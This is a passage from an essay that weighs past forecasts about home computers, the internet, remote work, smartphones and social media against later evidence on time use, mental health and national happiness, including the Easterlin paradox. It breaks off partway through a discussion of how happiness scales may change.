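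The political forecasts did badly. The researchers imagined voters settling routine questions by electronic referendum, and networks of voters backing hundreds of different slates, which might end the two-party system. They also pictured a home computer that would shop around for the best price on regular orders of two rolls of paper towels every week and a 25-pound bag of potatoes every other week. This forecast may still come true, because market researchers now survey people about purchases they make with the help of AI.

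The researchers' boldest claims were about the family. In the "electronic cottage", parents would work at home and decide what electronic schooling their children needed. Elderly relatives might earn money at a terminal, which would make them "more desirable to have around". People would choose their friends by shared interests rather than by age or class. In 1998 most adults still went out to work and most children still went to school. Pew chose its passages knowing how things had turned out, so they show that the researchers foresaw a good deal, but they can't be used to work out what fraction of the forecasts came true.

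Sceptics at the time were right about videotex. Lauren Weinstein of UCLA, replying on the same mailing list within days, noted that the 40 percent estimate left most homes without the service. Advertisers wanted better displays than the screens could offer, families would not want to tie up their only telephone line, and most trials had given people the equipment free. In Columbus, Ohio, subscribers to an interactive cable system mostly wanted to watch films and sport. Library Technology Guides (1982) records IRD's forecast that public videotex services would almost disappear by the end of the 1980s. These criticisms concerned the faults of one design, so anyone who took them as a forecast about home networks in general would have been badly wrong.

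### Shopping without shops

In the mid-1990s, forecasters disagreed about what people would use the internet for. *Alternative Uses of the Internet in Households* (Kraut, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 1999) listed its possible roles as a library, a shopping mall, an entertainment centre, or a means of talking to people, like the telephone. Bill Gates of Microsoft predicted in 1995 that people would carry a "wallet PC" with messages, maps and photographs, and would choose any programme they wanted to watch instead of waiting for the schedule. Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology foresaw personalised news, which he called the "Daily Me". Quartz, looking back at 25 predictions from those years, counts all three as successes. These predictions concern devices and services, and none includes a forecast of hours of use or of changes in how people feel.

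The best-known failed forecast is an article that the astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote for *Newsweek* in 1995. Stoll argued that online shopping was misconceived because buyers need to see goods and deal with people, and that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. He later called the article a "howler". Newspaper circulation has since fallen by more than half in most developed countries. Quartz judges every one of Stoll's claims wrong. This is too harsh, because Stoll also wrote that no CD-ROM could take the place of a competent teacher, and Quartz concedes that online learning did not replace classrooms.

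Ordinary Americans were more confident than Stoll. Evans and Saad report in *Futurecasting 2025 Had Mixed Results* that 56 percent of respondents to a 1998 Gallup poll expected online shopping to replace shops by 2025. That figure doesn't show how much shopping they expected to move online, so judging the forecast means deciding what "replace" meant.

Online sales made up 0.6 percent of American retail sales at the end of 1999, according to FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026). The Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) reports 17.1 percent for the second quarter of 2026, and its growth rates imply about 16.3 percent a year earlier. If "replace" meant that all sales would move online, the share of the forecast change that had happened by 2025 is (16.3 − 0.6) ÷ (100 − 0.6), or 0.16. If it meant half of all sales, the share is 0.32. Total retail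 sales include petrol and cars, so the figure for books or clothes alone would be higher.

On the literal reading, Stoll was closer than the poll's majority. If his forecast was effectively zero, he missed by 16 percentage points and they missed by 84. But he was wrong about the direction, and his error is still growing. In the third quarter of 2026, online sales rose 10.4 percent from a year earlier, compared with 5.6 percent for all retail, according to PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026). If both rates held, which is unlikely for that long, half of retail sales would be online by about 2050.

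### Lonely in cyberspace

Psychologists began measuring how the internet affected people who used it at home. In 1995 and 1996 a team at Carnegie Mellon University gave computers and free internet accounts to 256 people in 93 Pittsburgh families, according to the Belfer Center. The project, HomeNet, recruited them through school journalism programmes and community organisations. Software recorded each person's hours online and email, so the team did not have to rely on participants' memories. Surveys before and after measured social contact, loneliness and symptoms of depression.

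*Internet paradox* (1998), by Robert Kraut and colleagues, reported the first results, from 169 people in 73 of the households during their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more became lonelier and less socially involved, and their symptoms of depression increased, although they used it mainly to communicate. The *New York Times* reported this on its front page under the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace".

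Most of the effects were tiny. The average local social circle shrank from 24 people to 23, according to ABC-CLIO. Every family in the study had the internet, so the study compared heavier users with lighter ones. Kraut's team adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but an event during the study, such as a quarrel or a lost job, could have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to go online.

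Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001), in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, then added a third survey, from February 1998, and analysed the 208 people who had completed at least two. In the later period, heavier internet use was no longer associated with greater loneliness, and it was associated with fewer symptoms of depression instead of more. Only the link with stress persisted. The full paper appeared in 2002.

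Kiesler and colleagues could not tell why the harm had faded. The families may have learned to use the internet better, or the internet may have improved as more of their friends and relatives joined. When the study began, few of the people they knew were online, and the families had stronger social ties than most, so they may have lost more than others would have by spending time at the computer. If the harm faded because friends came online, a study of early adopters was a poor guide to a society in which everyone has the technology.

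The team also tried to run a randomised experiment. Starting in 1998, they followed 446 people in households that had recently bought a computer or a television. They offered free internet service to a randomly chosen half of the computer buyers and paid the others $225. Within six months 94 percent of the first group had internet access, but so did 84 percent of the second. Because the gap was only 10 percentage points, an effect of 1 point on some scale would show up as a difference of about 0.1 points between the groups, which a study of this size could hardly detect. The researchers abandoned the experimental analysis and went back to comparing heavier with lighter users.

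This time the results were mostly favourable. People who used the internet more saw friends and family face to face more often, had larger social circles and reported better mood, but also slightly more stress. They knew less about Pittsburgh and were less keen to stay there. Among heavy users, outgoing people became less lonely and shy people became lonelier. As the households went online over the year, the only home activity that declined overall was watching television.

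In 2000 Norman Nie and Lutz Erbring of Stanford University surveyed internet users and took a gloomier view. Email was the most popular use, according to Stanford's summary of the debate, but Nie and Erbring stressed that people spent most of their time online looking for information or amusing themselves alone. Other surveys produced conflicting results on whether heavy users saw more or less of their families. Kiesler and colleagues object that a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether the internet makes people withdrawn or withdrawn people like the internet. Their objection applies equally to surveys with positive findings.

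### How people do things, and for how long

Anderson and Stoneman instead asked whether the internet had changed national averages of time use. They found very little change in the four-country diaries, which ran from the 1970s to about 2000. They concluded that new technology had changed how people did things far more than how long they spent on them. People still worked and kept up with friends, but did some of it by email or text message. If that is right, forecasts of large changes in how people divide their day would nearly always be wrong, but a forecast that people would bank or read the news on a screen could be correct.

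The flat averages are weaker evidence than they seem because the diaries ended just as the internet was spreading. In Britain, only 14 percent of adults went online in 1999, compared with 61 percent in 2005. The averages also covered only weekdays and only people aged 20 to 59.

A British panel called Home Online allowed a closer test because the same people kept diaries before and after they went online. During their first year online, time on the web was not significantly linked to time spent socialising. It mainly replaced watching television and doing nothing. Over the first two years, each extra hour online was associated with 6 fewer minutes of socialising. Anderson and Stoneman think that people need time to settle into a routine before any effect shows. Shrinking social lives may also have led people to spend more time online.

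The table shows how 6 minutes an hour would change a national average, assuming that it is a true effect and stays the same however long people are online. The hours in the middle column are invented.

| Adults online | Hours online a day, per user | Fall in socialising, averaged over all adults |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (Britain, 1999) | 1 | 0.8 minutes a day |
| 61% (Britain, 2005) | 1 | 3.7 minutes a day |
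| 100% | 3 | 18 minutes a day |

A fall of less than a minute would be too small to notice in diaries that stopped around 2000, so the flat lines are consistent with an effect that grew large later, once smartphones had put far more of the day online. For comparison, television owners in the 1965 diaries gave up about 15 minutes of social life outside the home for each hour of viewing. The study designs differ too much to rank the two precisely, but an hour online in the early years seems to have reduced social time less than an hour of television did.

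Later figures on work and television fit Anderson and Stoneman's reading well. Americans' weekly viewing rose by only about an hour between the mid-1970s and 2005. Their annual working hours fell by only about 4 percent between 2000 and 2024, although email and video calls changed much office work.

Broad enough categories favour their reading, however, because almost any change then counts as a change in how people do things. If an evening with friends becomes an evening of messages, it might still be recorded as socialising, or as computer use, depending on how the researchers code it. How people keep in touch can also matter as much as how long they spend doing it. In the first HomeNet study, time spent talking to someone face to face made people feel closer to them, but time spent emailing did not. A diary that recorded an unchanged hour of "keeping in touch" would miss that difference.

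The internet may also have affected some groups more than others. In a British survey from the 2005 election, people with little interest in politics were more likely to vote if they often looked up political information online. Among people who were already interested, internet use made no difference. The first group may include people who were just becoming interested, in which case their internet use reflected that change rather than causing it. Either way, the result falls far short of the electronic referendums forecast in 1982.

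### Working from home

Remote work is the clearest example of a change that forecasters predicted correctly but expected decades too early. In 1901, H. G. Wells thought the telephone would let some businessmen stay at home. The 1982 researchers expected men and women to do much of their work at a home terminal by 1998, and 52 percent of Gallup's respondents in 1998 expected remote work to be widespread by 2025.

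For two decades after that, the forecast looked wrong. People worked from home on fewer than 5 percent of paid days before the pandemic, according to HRD's *New study shows work from home is settling down*. Lack of equipment can't have been the main obstacle, because 69 percent of American adults already had internet access by the mid-2000s. Then Covid-19 sent a large part of the workforce home at once. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *SWAA September 2026 Updates*, found that people still worked from home on about 26 percent of paid days in July 2026.

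Nobody in 1998 said how much remote work would count as widespread, so the score depends on the threshold. For simplicity, the table treats the 1998 level as zero.

| Meaning of "widespread" | Realised share before the pandemic | Realised share, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One paid day in five | below 0.25 | 1.3 |
| Half of paid days | below 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Nearly all paid days | about 0.05 or less | about 0.26 |

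A reviewer would have called this forecast a failure in 2019 but could fairly call it a success in 2026. Barrero and colleagues calculate that the pandemic's lasting effect on remote work equalled almost 40 years of growth at the pre-pandemic pace. Without the pandemic, remote work would have reached its present level in the late 2050s, about sixty years after the date in the 1982 study. Three-quarters of Gallup's respondents also expected a deadly new disease by 2025, but the forecasts of home working were based on the spread of the technology, which alone would have produced the change very slowly.

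The earlier figures come from time diaries and count days with at least six hours of paid work at home, while the later ones come from an online survey that asks people about each day of the past week. Barrero and colleagues warn that their sample may include too many people who are comfortable with technology, so 26 percent may be somewhat high. However, the rise from under 5 percent is too large for this bias to explain.

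The 1982 researchers were also right about who would work from home. Remote work is most common in finance, technology and professional services, and people with graduate degrees worked 32.7 percent of their paid days at home in 2026, compared with 19.1 percent for people with no more than a high school education. But the electronic cottage remains unusual. Over the year to August 2026, 12 percent of full-time employees worked entirely from home, 62 percent worked entirely on site and 26 percent did some of each.

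The present level of working from home may not last either. Among people with graduate degrees, the share of days worked at home fell from 36.0 percent in 2023 to 32.7 percent in 2026. Workers who have tried it would like about half a day a week more at home than they get, while employers plan for roughly the current amount.

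## Smartphones, social media and mental health

Home computers limited internet use to a desk, but smartphones let people go online all day and almost anywhere. Phone makers and analysts underestimated how many people would buy smartphones. Later forecasts addressed wellbeing, and experts disagreed over whether digital life would help or harm people. Experiments have since found that adults who give up social media feel only slightly better on average. Few large experiments have tested adolescents, so researchers still dispute the most serious warning, that social media harms adolescents' mental health.

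### What forecasters expected

When Steve Jobs of Apple introduced the iPhone in January 2007, he called making calls its "killer app". He aimed to sell 10 million in 2008, about 1 percent of the world market for mobile phones, but Apple sold nearly 14 million that year. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, saw "no chance" of the iPhone gaining significant market share and suggested it might get 2 or 3 percent. By 2015 about one in eight phones sold worldwide was an iPhone, four to six times Ballmer's figure.

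Analysts also underestimated sales of smartphones in general. In 2009 the research firm Gartner forecast sales of about 525 million in 2012, up from roughly 170 million. Actual sales were about 680 million, so the realised share was (680 − 170) ÷ (525 − 170), or 1.44. None of these forecasts estimated how many hours people would spend on their phones, and Jobs's remark about calls poorly predicted how people would use the device.

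By 2018, warnings about technology's effects on mental health were common. According to Pew Research Center's *The state of play for technology and looming changes*, the psychologist Jean Twenge had suggested that technology might be destroying a generation and had published research linking heavy use to teenage depression and suicide. That winter, Pew and Elon University asked experts how digital life would affect wellbeing over the next decade. Pew's *The Future of Well-Being in a Tech-Saturated World* reports that 47 percent expected more help than harm, 32 percent expected more harm than help, and 21 percent expected little change.

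The hopeful experts expected easier contact with distant relatives, better health monitoring, and cheap voice-controlled devices that would make older people less isolated. In Pew Research Center's *Hopes for the future of the digital life*, the futurist Frank Feather revived the forecast of shorter working weeks. The writer Nicholas Carr, however, thought that heavy phone and internet use probably caused anxiety and weakened memory and empathy. David Rosenthal, a retired Stanford engineer, predicted that companies would take up more and more of people's attention because their profits depended on it.

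These percentages are a weak guide to expert opinion. Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts* explains that it invited nearly 10,000 people, including interested members of the public, and that 1,150 answered at least one question. The forecasts cover a decade ending around the start of 2028, so it is too early to check them. Even when the decade is over, a rise or fall in wellbeing won't by itself show whether digital life helped.

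### Hours on the phone, hours with friends

Phones can log their own use, which avoids errors of memory. Noah Castelo and colleagues published an experiment in 2025 with American and Canadian adults, whose phones recorded an average of more than five hours of use a day before it began. These people had volunteered to cut down, so they were probably heavier users than most. For teenagers, Shannon (2026), in *Survey*, cites a 2023 Gallup figure of nearly five hours a day on social media alone. That figure comes from teenagers' own estimates, which are likely to be too high for the same reasons that people overestimate housework.

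Official time diaries show far less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that in 2025 Americans spent 37 minutes a day playing games or using a computer for leisure, a category that includes social media, compared with 25 minutes in 2015. Those aged 15 to 19 spent 1.5 hours. Because the survey records only main activities, it misses most of the time people spend looking at a phone on the bus, at lunch or during a film. The diaries therefore can't be used to test Rosenthal's forecast about attention, and they understate how much smartphones changed daily life.

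They are better at measuring time with other people. Americans spent 45 minutes a day socialising two decades ago and 35 minutes in 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*). Among 15- to 24-year-olds, the figure fell from an hour to 35 minutes. Most of the overall fall came after 2015, when the average was 41 minutes.

The share of people who socialised on an average day fell from 38 percent in 2015 to 30 percent in 2025. Those who did socialise spent at least as long on it as before, about 108 minutes in 2015 and 117 in 2025. These figures come from dividing the average minutes across all people by the share who socialised.

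Young people also spend more time alone. Voronoi's *Young Americans spend much more time alone*, which uses the same survey, reports that people aged 15 to 29 spent about four hours a day alone in 2010 and six in 2023. The rise was slow in the late 2010s and sharp during the pandemic, and it has not reversed. Most young Americans already had a smartphone before 2020, so if phones were the only cause, more of the rise should have come by then. The survey also counts people as alone if nobody is physically present, even if they are on a video call, so it captures a real fall in face-to-face company but misses some contact that has moved online.

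### Leaving Facebook, or the whole internet

Experiments can test whether social media makes people unhappy, and researchers usually report the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

In 2018 Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid a randomly chosen group of American Facebook users to leave the site for the four weeks before the midterm elections. The main comparison included about 1,700 people. Those who left gained about an hour a day, and their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news, and they used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

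A second experiment was about 20 times as large. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election, all adults who used the site for at least 15 minutes a day. A randomly chosen 27 percent were offered $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest were offered $25 to stay off for only the first week. Afterwards people reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Staying off for six weeks rather than one improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested.

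In a more drastic experiment, Castelo and colleagues had 467 people install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks, while calls, text messages and other computers still worked. Half started at once, and the other half served as a comparison group for two weeks before starting. Average phone use in the first group fell by about half, and wellbeing and mental health improved by roughly half a standard deviation.

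| What changed | People | Length | Effect on wellbeing or mental health, in standard deviations | New percentile of a person who started in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook, 2018 | about 1,700 | 4 weeks | +0.09 | 54th |
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | 6 weeks, compared with 1 | +0.060 | 52nd |
| Leaving Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | 6 weeks, compared with 1 | +0.041 | 52nd |
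| Blocking mobile internet | 467 | 2 weeks | about +0.5 | 69th |
| Facebook's arrival at colleges, 2004–05 | students at 775 colleges | not fixed | −0.085 | 47th |

The last row comes from Braghieri, Levy and Makarin's study, which used Facebook's staggered arrival at colleges as a natural experiment. Facebook had no news feed then, as Allcott and colleagues point out, so its effect on students today could be quite different.

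The average psychological treatment improves people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, according to research that Allcott and colleagues cite. Leaving Facebook had about a fifth of that effect. This benefit is small for one person but could matter across millions of people.

The large effect of blocking mobile internet probably has several causes. In the 2020 experiment, app-tracking software showed that people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. Castelo's participants gave up far more screen time and reported spending more time with people in person, exercising and outdoors. They also knew the experiment's purpose and may have expected to feel better. Only about a quarter of them kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days. A result this large needs to be repeated with more people,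 and with people who had not set out to use their phones less.

In the experiments on individuals, people left social media while their friends stayed. Leaving alone could do less good than leaving together, since the friends are still looking at their phones, or more good, since a person who leaves can still meet friends who organise their social lives online. Braghieri and colleagues avoided this problem because Facebook reached whole colleges at once, but their estimate is also below 0.1.

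### The dispute over adolescents

The strongest warnings concern teenagers, whom the large experiments did not include. Twenge and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argue that smartphones and social media are a main cause of the decline in young people's mental health. In his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*, Haidt dates the change to 2010–2015, when he says teenagers moved much of their social lives onto phones and lost sleep, concentration and time with friends. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in *Nature*, replied that science does not support the claim that technology is rewiring children's brains and causing an epidemic of mental illness. The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski have argued that the measured links are small and depend on the method of analysis.

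Few people on either side of the debate deny that American teenagers are doing worse. Allcott and colleagues cite an index of how young people feel that fell by 0.37 standard deviations from 2008 to 2022, enough to move someone from the median to about the 36th percentile. The two sides disagree about how much of that decline smartphones and social media caused.

Researchers disagree partly about which numbers to use. In 2019 Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the differences in their wellbeing, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Twenge and Haidt object that the analysis combined social media with television and games, and girls with boys. For girls' use of social media alone, they and their colleagues found correlations of around 0.2, which explains 4 percent of the differences,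 or ten times as much. With a correlation of 0.2, a girl whose social media use is two standard deviations above average would be at about the 34th percentile for mental health, compared with about the 45th for a similarly heavy user of digital technology if the correlation is 0.06.

Twenge and Haidt make a good case for looking at girls and social media separately, but a correlation of 0.2 doesn't show that social media caused the harm, because unhappy girls may spend more time online. Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, and the results differed from their experimental results in unpredictable directions. This weakens the correlations cited by both sides of the debate, small and large.

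Following the same teenagers over time provides somewhat better evidence. In 2022 Orben, Przybylski and two colleagues studied British data on people aged 10 to 21. Heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13, for boys aged 14 and 15, and for both at 19. Lower life satisfaction also predicted heavier use a year later, so each probably affects the other. *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) reports Australian research suggesting that starting later is better. But families who delay probably differ in other ways too, such as how closely parents supervise their children.

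The two sides also read the experiments differently. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 of them and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that his average included experiments lasting less than a week, in which people may still have been missing their phones, and that longer ones tended to find benefits. The four-week and six-week experiments fit this pattern, although the gains were small.

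Haidt argues more broadly that the harm is collective. If every classmate is on a phone, a girl who puts hers away doesn't get back the conversations they would have had. Experiments on individuals would then miss most of the damage. The closest available test is the estimate for Facebook's arrival at colleges, 0.085, which is a little under a quarter of the 0.37 decline. The two figures come from different measures, and college students in 2004 had no smartphones, so the true share for teenagers could be much lower or much higher.

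Odgers points to other possible causes, including economic hardship, violence, discrimination and the opioid epidemic. Under-25s also became happier in most countries while smartphones spread, which is evidence against a simple version of Haidt's theory. But smartphones could still be harmful in the countries where young people became unhappier, if teenagers there used them differently or had more time with other people for phones to replace.

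Smartphones and social media probably do some harm, especially to girls in early adolescence and to heavy users. The evidence doesn't support the claim that phones have ruined a generation, and nobody has measured what share of the decline in young people's mental health they caused. Haidt thinks the risk justifies acting now. Odgers worries that blaming phones will draw attention and money away from other causes.

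### School phone bans and Australia's age limit

School phone bans give researchers another way to test the warnings, but the results conflict. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues at the University of Birmingham compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 English schools, and reported in 2025 that pupils at schools with strict phone rules had no better mental wellbeing than those at other schools. They used their phones less at school but not less overall. In Norway, Sara Abrahamsson found in 2024 that girls sought less care for psychological symptoms after their schools banned phones, and that bullying fell. David Figlio and Umut Özek reported in 2025 that a ban in Florida was followed by more suspensions in the first year and better test scores in the second.

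The Norwegian study isolates the effect of a ban better because it follows schools before and after, while the English one compares schools that may already have differed. But the English finding about total use suggests that a ban might do little because a school controls only part of a teenager's day.

Australia went further, and since 10 December 2025 has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026), from the country's online safety regulator, eSafety. That figure is a poor measure of how many children left, because a child can have accounts on several platforms or open a new one.

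Surveys of children found a much smaller change. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law took effect and again about three months afterwards. The share with at least one restricted account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. Half of the children who still had one said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The children's sleep, self-esteem, distress, wellbeing and time spent with friends did not change, but they used messaging apps and online games more often.

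The survey also tested a set of forecasts, because it had asked the children beforehand how they thought the law would affect them.

| Effect on the child | Expected before the law | Reported after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 43.8% | 19.9% |
| None | 29% | 65.4% |
| Positive | 19.3% | 11.5% |

Some children feared losing touch with friends or relatives overseas, while others hoped for less screen time and less bullying. Both groups overestimated the law's effect, mostly because it had changed so little for them. They were therefore wrong about how well the law would work, but the survey can't show whether they were wrong about life without social media.

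A separate study, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), found even less change in behaviour among the 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 it followed over the same months. More than 85 percent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). This figure is far above eSafety's 42 percent, partly because it includes children who borrowed someone else's account and because eSafety's sample included 10- and 11-year-olds. Daily use held steady at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. If the older teenagers show what would have happened without the law, the law may have slightly limited use among the younger ones, though the groups are small.

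Social pressure makes a partial ban hard to sustain. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, surveyed Australian teenagers four months after the law began and found that about 25 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying. Two months later, only about 5 percent were. Teenagers said they would comply only once two-thirds of their peers did, and they saw those who complied as less popular. However, the share of children who told eSafety that most people their age used social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 percent, an early sign of movement the other way.

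The Australian law has not yet tested Haidt's argument that the benefits come when everyone leaves together, because so few have left. One researcher quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British service for journalists, said the findings challenge talk of age limits as "silver bullets". The findings cast doubt on whether passing such a law is enough, but they don't show that leaving social media would do children no good. By October 2026 Australia was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube over the rule, according to *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stricter enforcement would make the next surveys more informative.

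In 2018 the sociologist Douglas Massey, one of Pew's experts, doubted that elected governments would be able to regulate social media for the benefit of the many. Australia has since passed a law, and several other countries are moving to copy it, but its first six months fit his doubt that governments could make such rules work.

### The same alarm each time

In a 2020 paper on the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", Orben argues that the alarm about phones follows an old pattern, beginning her account with radio. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. People later had similar worries about television, video games and social media, and now have them about chatbot companions.

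Orben's explanation is that when a new technology becomes popular among young people, parents worry and politicians ask scientists for answers. Researchers have no theory to carry over from the previous technology, so they start again with basic questions about whether more hours of use are associated with more harm. Good evidence takes years to gather, and by then the public has grown used to the technology and begun to worry about the next one.

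Haidt replies that earlier false alarms don't show that this one is false. He adds that radio and television did not coincide with a comparable decline in young people's mental health, and that people have their phones with them all day, unlike their televisions.

If people raise an alarm about every new medium, harmful or not, the alarm is not evidence of harm or safety, and the question has to be settled by measuring the effects. Not all earlier alarms were false. Warnings that television would damage children's learning look exaggerated for the 1950s, but television did lower voter turnout and reduce visits to friends. This history is a reason to doubt the most extreme claims about phones, but it gives some support to the more modest warning that they reduce the time people spend together.

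## Whether national happiness responds to new technology

The dispute about phones concerns a decline among young people in a few countries. Among Americans as a whole, reported happiness has changed little since the 1940s, while appliances, cars, television and the internet spread. Both the forecasters who promised happier lives and the critics who warned of misery seem to have been wrong, though a flat average has several possible explanations, and some are consistent with large gains.

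### The American record

Easterlin's *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974) compared opinion polls from 1946 to 1970. The share of Americans who called themselves "very happy" rose from 39 percent in 1946 to 53 percent in 1957, then fell to 43 percent by 1970, about where it had been in 1947. Income per person grew by more than half over the same period. Yet at any one time, richer people were happier than poorer people. In December 1970, 56 percent of people in the highest income group called themselves very happy, compared with 29 percent in the lowest. Economists call this combination the Easterlin paradox.

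The table sets Easterlin's figures, from the polls nearest each date, beside ownership figures from official and industry surveys.

| | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes with a television | 9% | 87% | 95% |
| Families with a car | 59% | 77% | 82% |
| Homes with air conditioning | not recorded | 12% | 36% |
| Adults "very happy" | 43% (1948), 47% (1952) | 53% (1957), 47% (1963) | 43% |

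Happiness rose 10 points from 1948 to 1957 and fell 10 points from 1957 to 1970, so television could seem to have raised or lowered it depending on the period studied. In an early survey about Americans' hopes, 40 percent mentioned their own health, 29 percent their children, and only 5 percent modern conveniences.

The later record is similar. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) compiled American answers to the 0-to-10 ladder question used in the World Happiness Report. Averages from ten surveys between 1959 and 1989 ranged from 6.42 to 6.81, with no clear trend. The average reached 7.28 in 2008, but most of that rise came when the data source changed from one survey to another.

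### The dispute over growth

Stevenson and Wolfers (2008) challenged the paradox in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*. They found that happiness rose with income within countries over time, by about as much as expected from the difference in happiness between rich and poor people. They attributed Japan's flat happiness trend partly to changes in the survey questions, but accepted that the United States was an exception.

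Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, used polls from more than 150 countries between 2009 and 2019. Other things equal, a person with double the income scored about 0.3 points higher on the ladder. In poor countries, growth raised happiness. In rich countries, income had no significant effect after controlling for health and social support.

O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, objects that a short period mixes long-run growth with recessions and recoveries, when happiness does follow the economy. O'Connor and Easterlin compared long-run trends in up to 123 countries and found no reliable link between economic growth and happiness, even among 71 less-developed countries. Nigeria's income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, but average life satisfaction fell.

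The two sides disagree less than they seem to. O'Connor stresses that, even on the largest estimate, an extra percentage point of annual growth would take about 100 years to raise happiness by one point. But a century of that extra growth would make a country 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been, and the simple comparison of rich and poor countries by Oparina and colleagues implies a gain of only about 0.6 points from the same difference in income. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the long-run effect differs reliably from zero. Growth is also only a rough stand-in for household technology, since it includes everything else a country produces.

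The American trend still falls short of these estimates. Income per person roughly doubled between 1959 and 1989, which should have raised the average ladder score by about 0.3 points, but the score fell by 0.14.

### Getting used to things

One explanation is adaptation, in which reported happiness returns towards its earlier level after a change. Replication Index (2026) gives the example of a lottery winner who enjoys caviar for breakfast until it becomes ordinary.

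The classic study of adaptation, by Philip Brickman and colleagues in 1978, is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. On a scale from 0 to 5, 22 lottery winners averaged 4.00 for present happiness and 22 similar people who had not won averaged 3.82. But 29 people paralysed in accidents averaged 2.96, and Prati and Senik point out that they had therefore not fully adapted. Brickman's team also had no measurements from before the win or the accident.

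A randomised experiment gives a better test. Sebastian Galiani, Paul Gertler and Raimundo Undurraga studied a charity that gave simple prefabricated houses to poor families in Latin America, chosen by lottery. The families' life satisfaction rose substantially, but about 60 percent of the gain had disappeared after another eight months on average. If people respond to a washing machine as these families did to a house, most of the gain measured soon after it arrived would have disappeared two years later.

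People adapt to some changes more than others. Australian research summarised by UTS (2020) found that marriage, childbirth and financial gains raise life satisfaction only temporarily, while bereavement, injury and financial loss have larger total effects. Easterlin thought people adapt less to changes in health and family life than to changes in possessions. If so, a vaccine or a technology that keeps friends apart should affect happiness for longer than a better oven would.

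### Keeping up with the neighbours

Easterlin preferred another explanation, that people judge what they have against what others have. He quoted Karl Marx's remark that a little house shrinks into a hut when a palace goes up beside it. In the simplest version, which Easterlin took from the economist James Duesenberry, satisfaction depends on a ratio:

satisfaction = own consumption ÷ average consumption of others

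A family that consumes twice the local average has a consumption ratio of 2. If everyone else catches up, the ratio falls to 1, although the family has lost nothing. If happiness depends on this ratio, technology that reaches every home would leave average national happiness where it started, even though early buyers gained at first. This would explain both halves of the paradox, that richer people are happier than their neighbours but a country does not become happier as everyone gets richer.

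Peter Kuhn and colleagues used a Dutch lottery as a natural experiment. Each week it drew a postcode and gave cash and a BMW to ticket holders who lived there. They found that people who lived next door to winners, and had not bought tickets themselves, became more likely to buy cars. But about six months later neither the winners nor their neighbours reported a change in happiness, so the study doesn't support the idea that envy made the neighbours miserable. Stevenson and Wolfers also see only a limited role for comparison, because people in rich countries are happier than people in poor ones by roughly the margin that separates rich and poor individuals. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots, this gap between countries should not exist. Easterlin replies that the countries that grew rich early also adopted safety nets and full-employment policies earlier, and that these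 made their people happier.

### When the scale itself changes

The remaining explanation is that people became happier but rated themselves more strictly. Easterlin compared happiness with height. If a survey asked Americans and Indians whether they were "very tall", "fairly tall" or "not very tall", the answers might look much alike, even though Americans were taller on average, because people in each country would judge themselves by local standards. He used the analogy to explain how people judge their happiness by comparison with others, but it also illustrates how ratings could stay the same if people became happier and their standards rose.

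Prati and Senik tried to correct for this with an old question that asked people where they had stood on the ladder five years earlier. Americans in 1959 put themselves at 6.58 on average. In 1964 they put themselves at 6.81, but placed their lives of five years earlier at 5.92. Prati and Senik added 0.12 to that figure for faulty memory, having found that people underrate their past satisfaction by about that much after only two weeks. They then treated the remaining difference as a change in the scale. If the bottom of the ladder stayed fixed and the top moved up:

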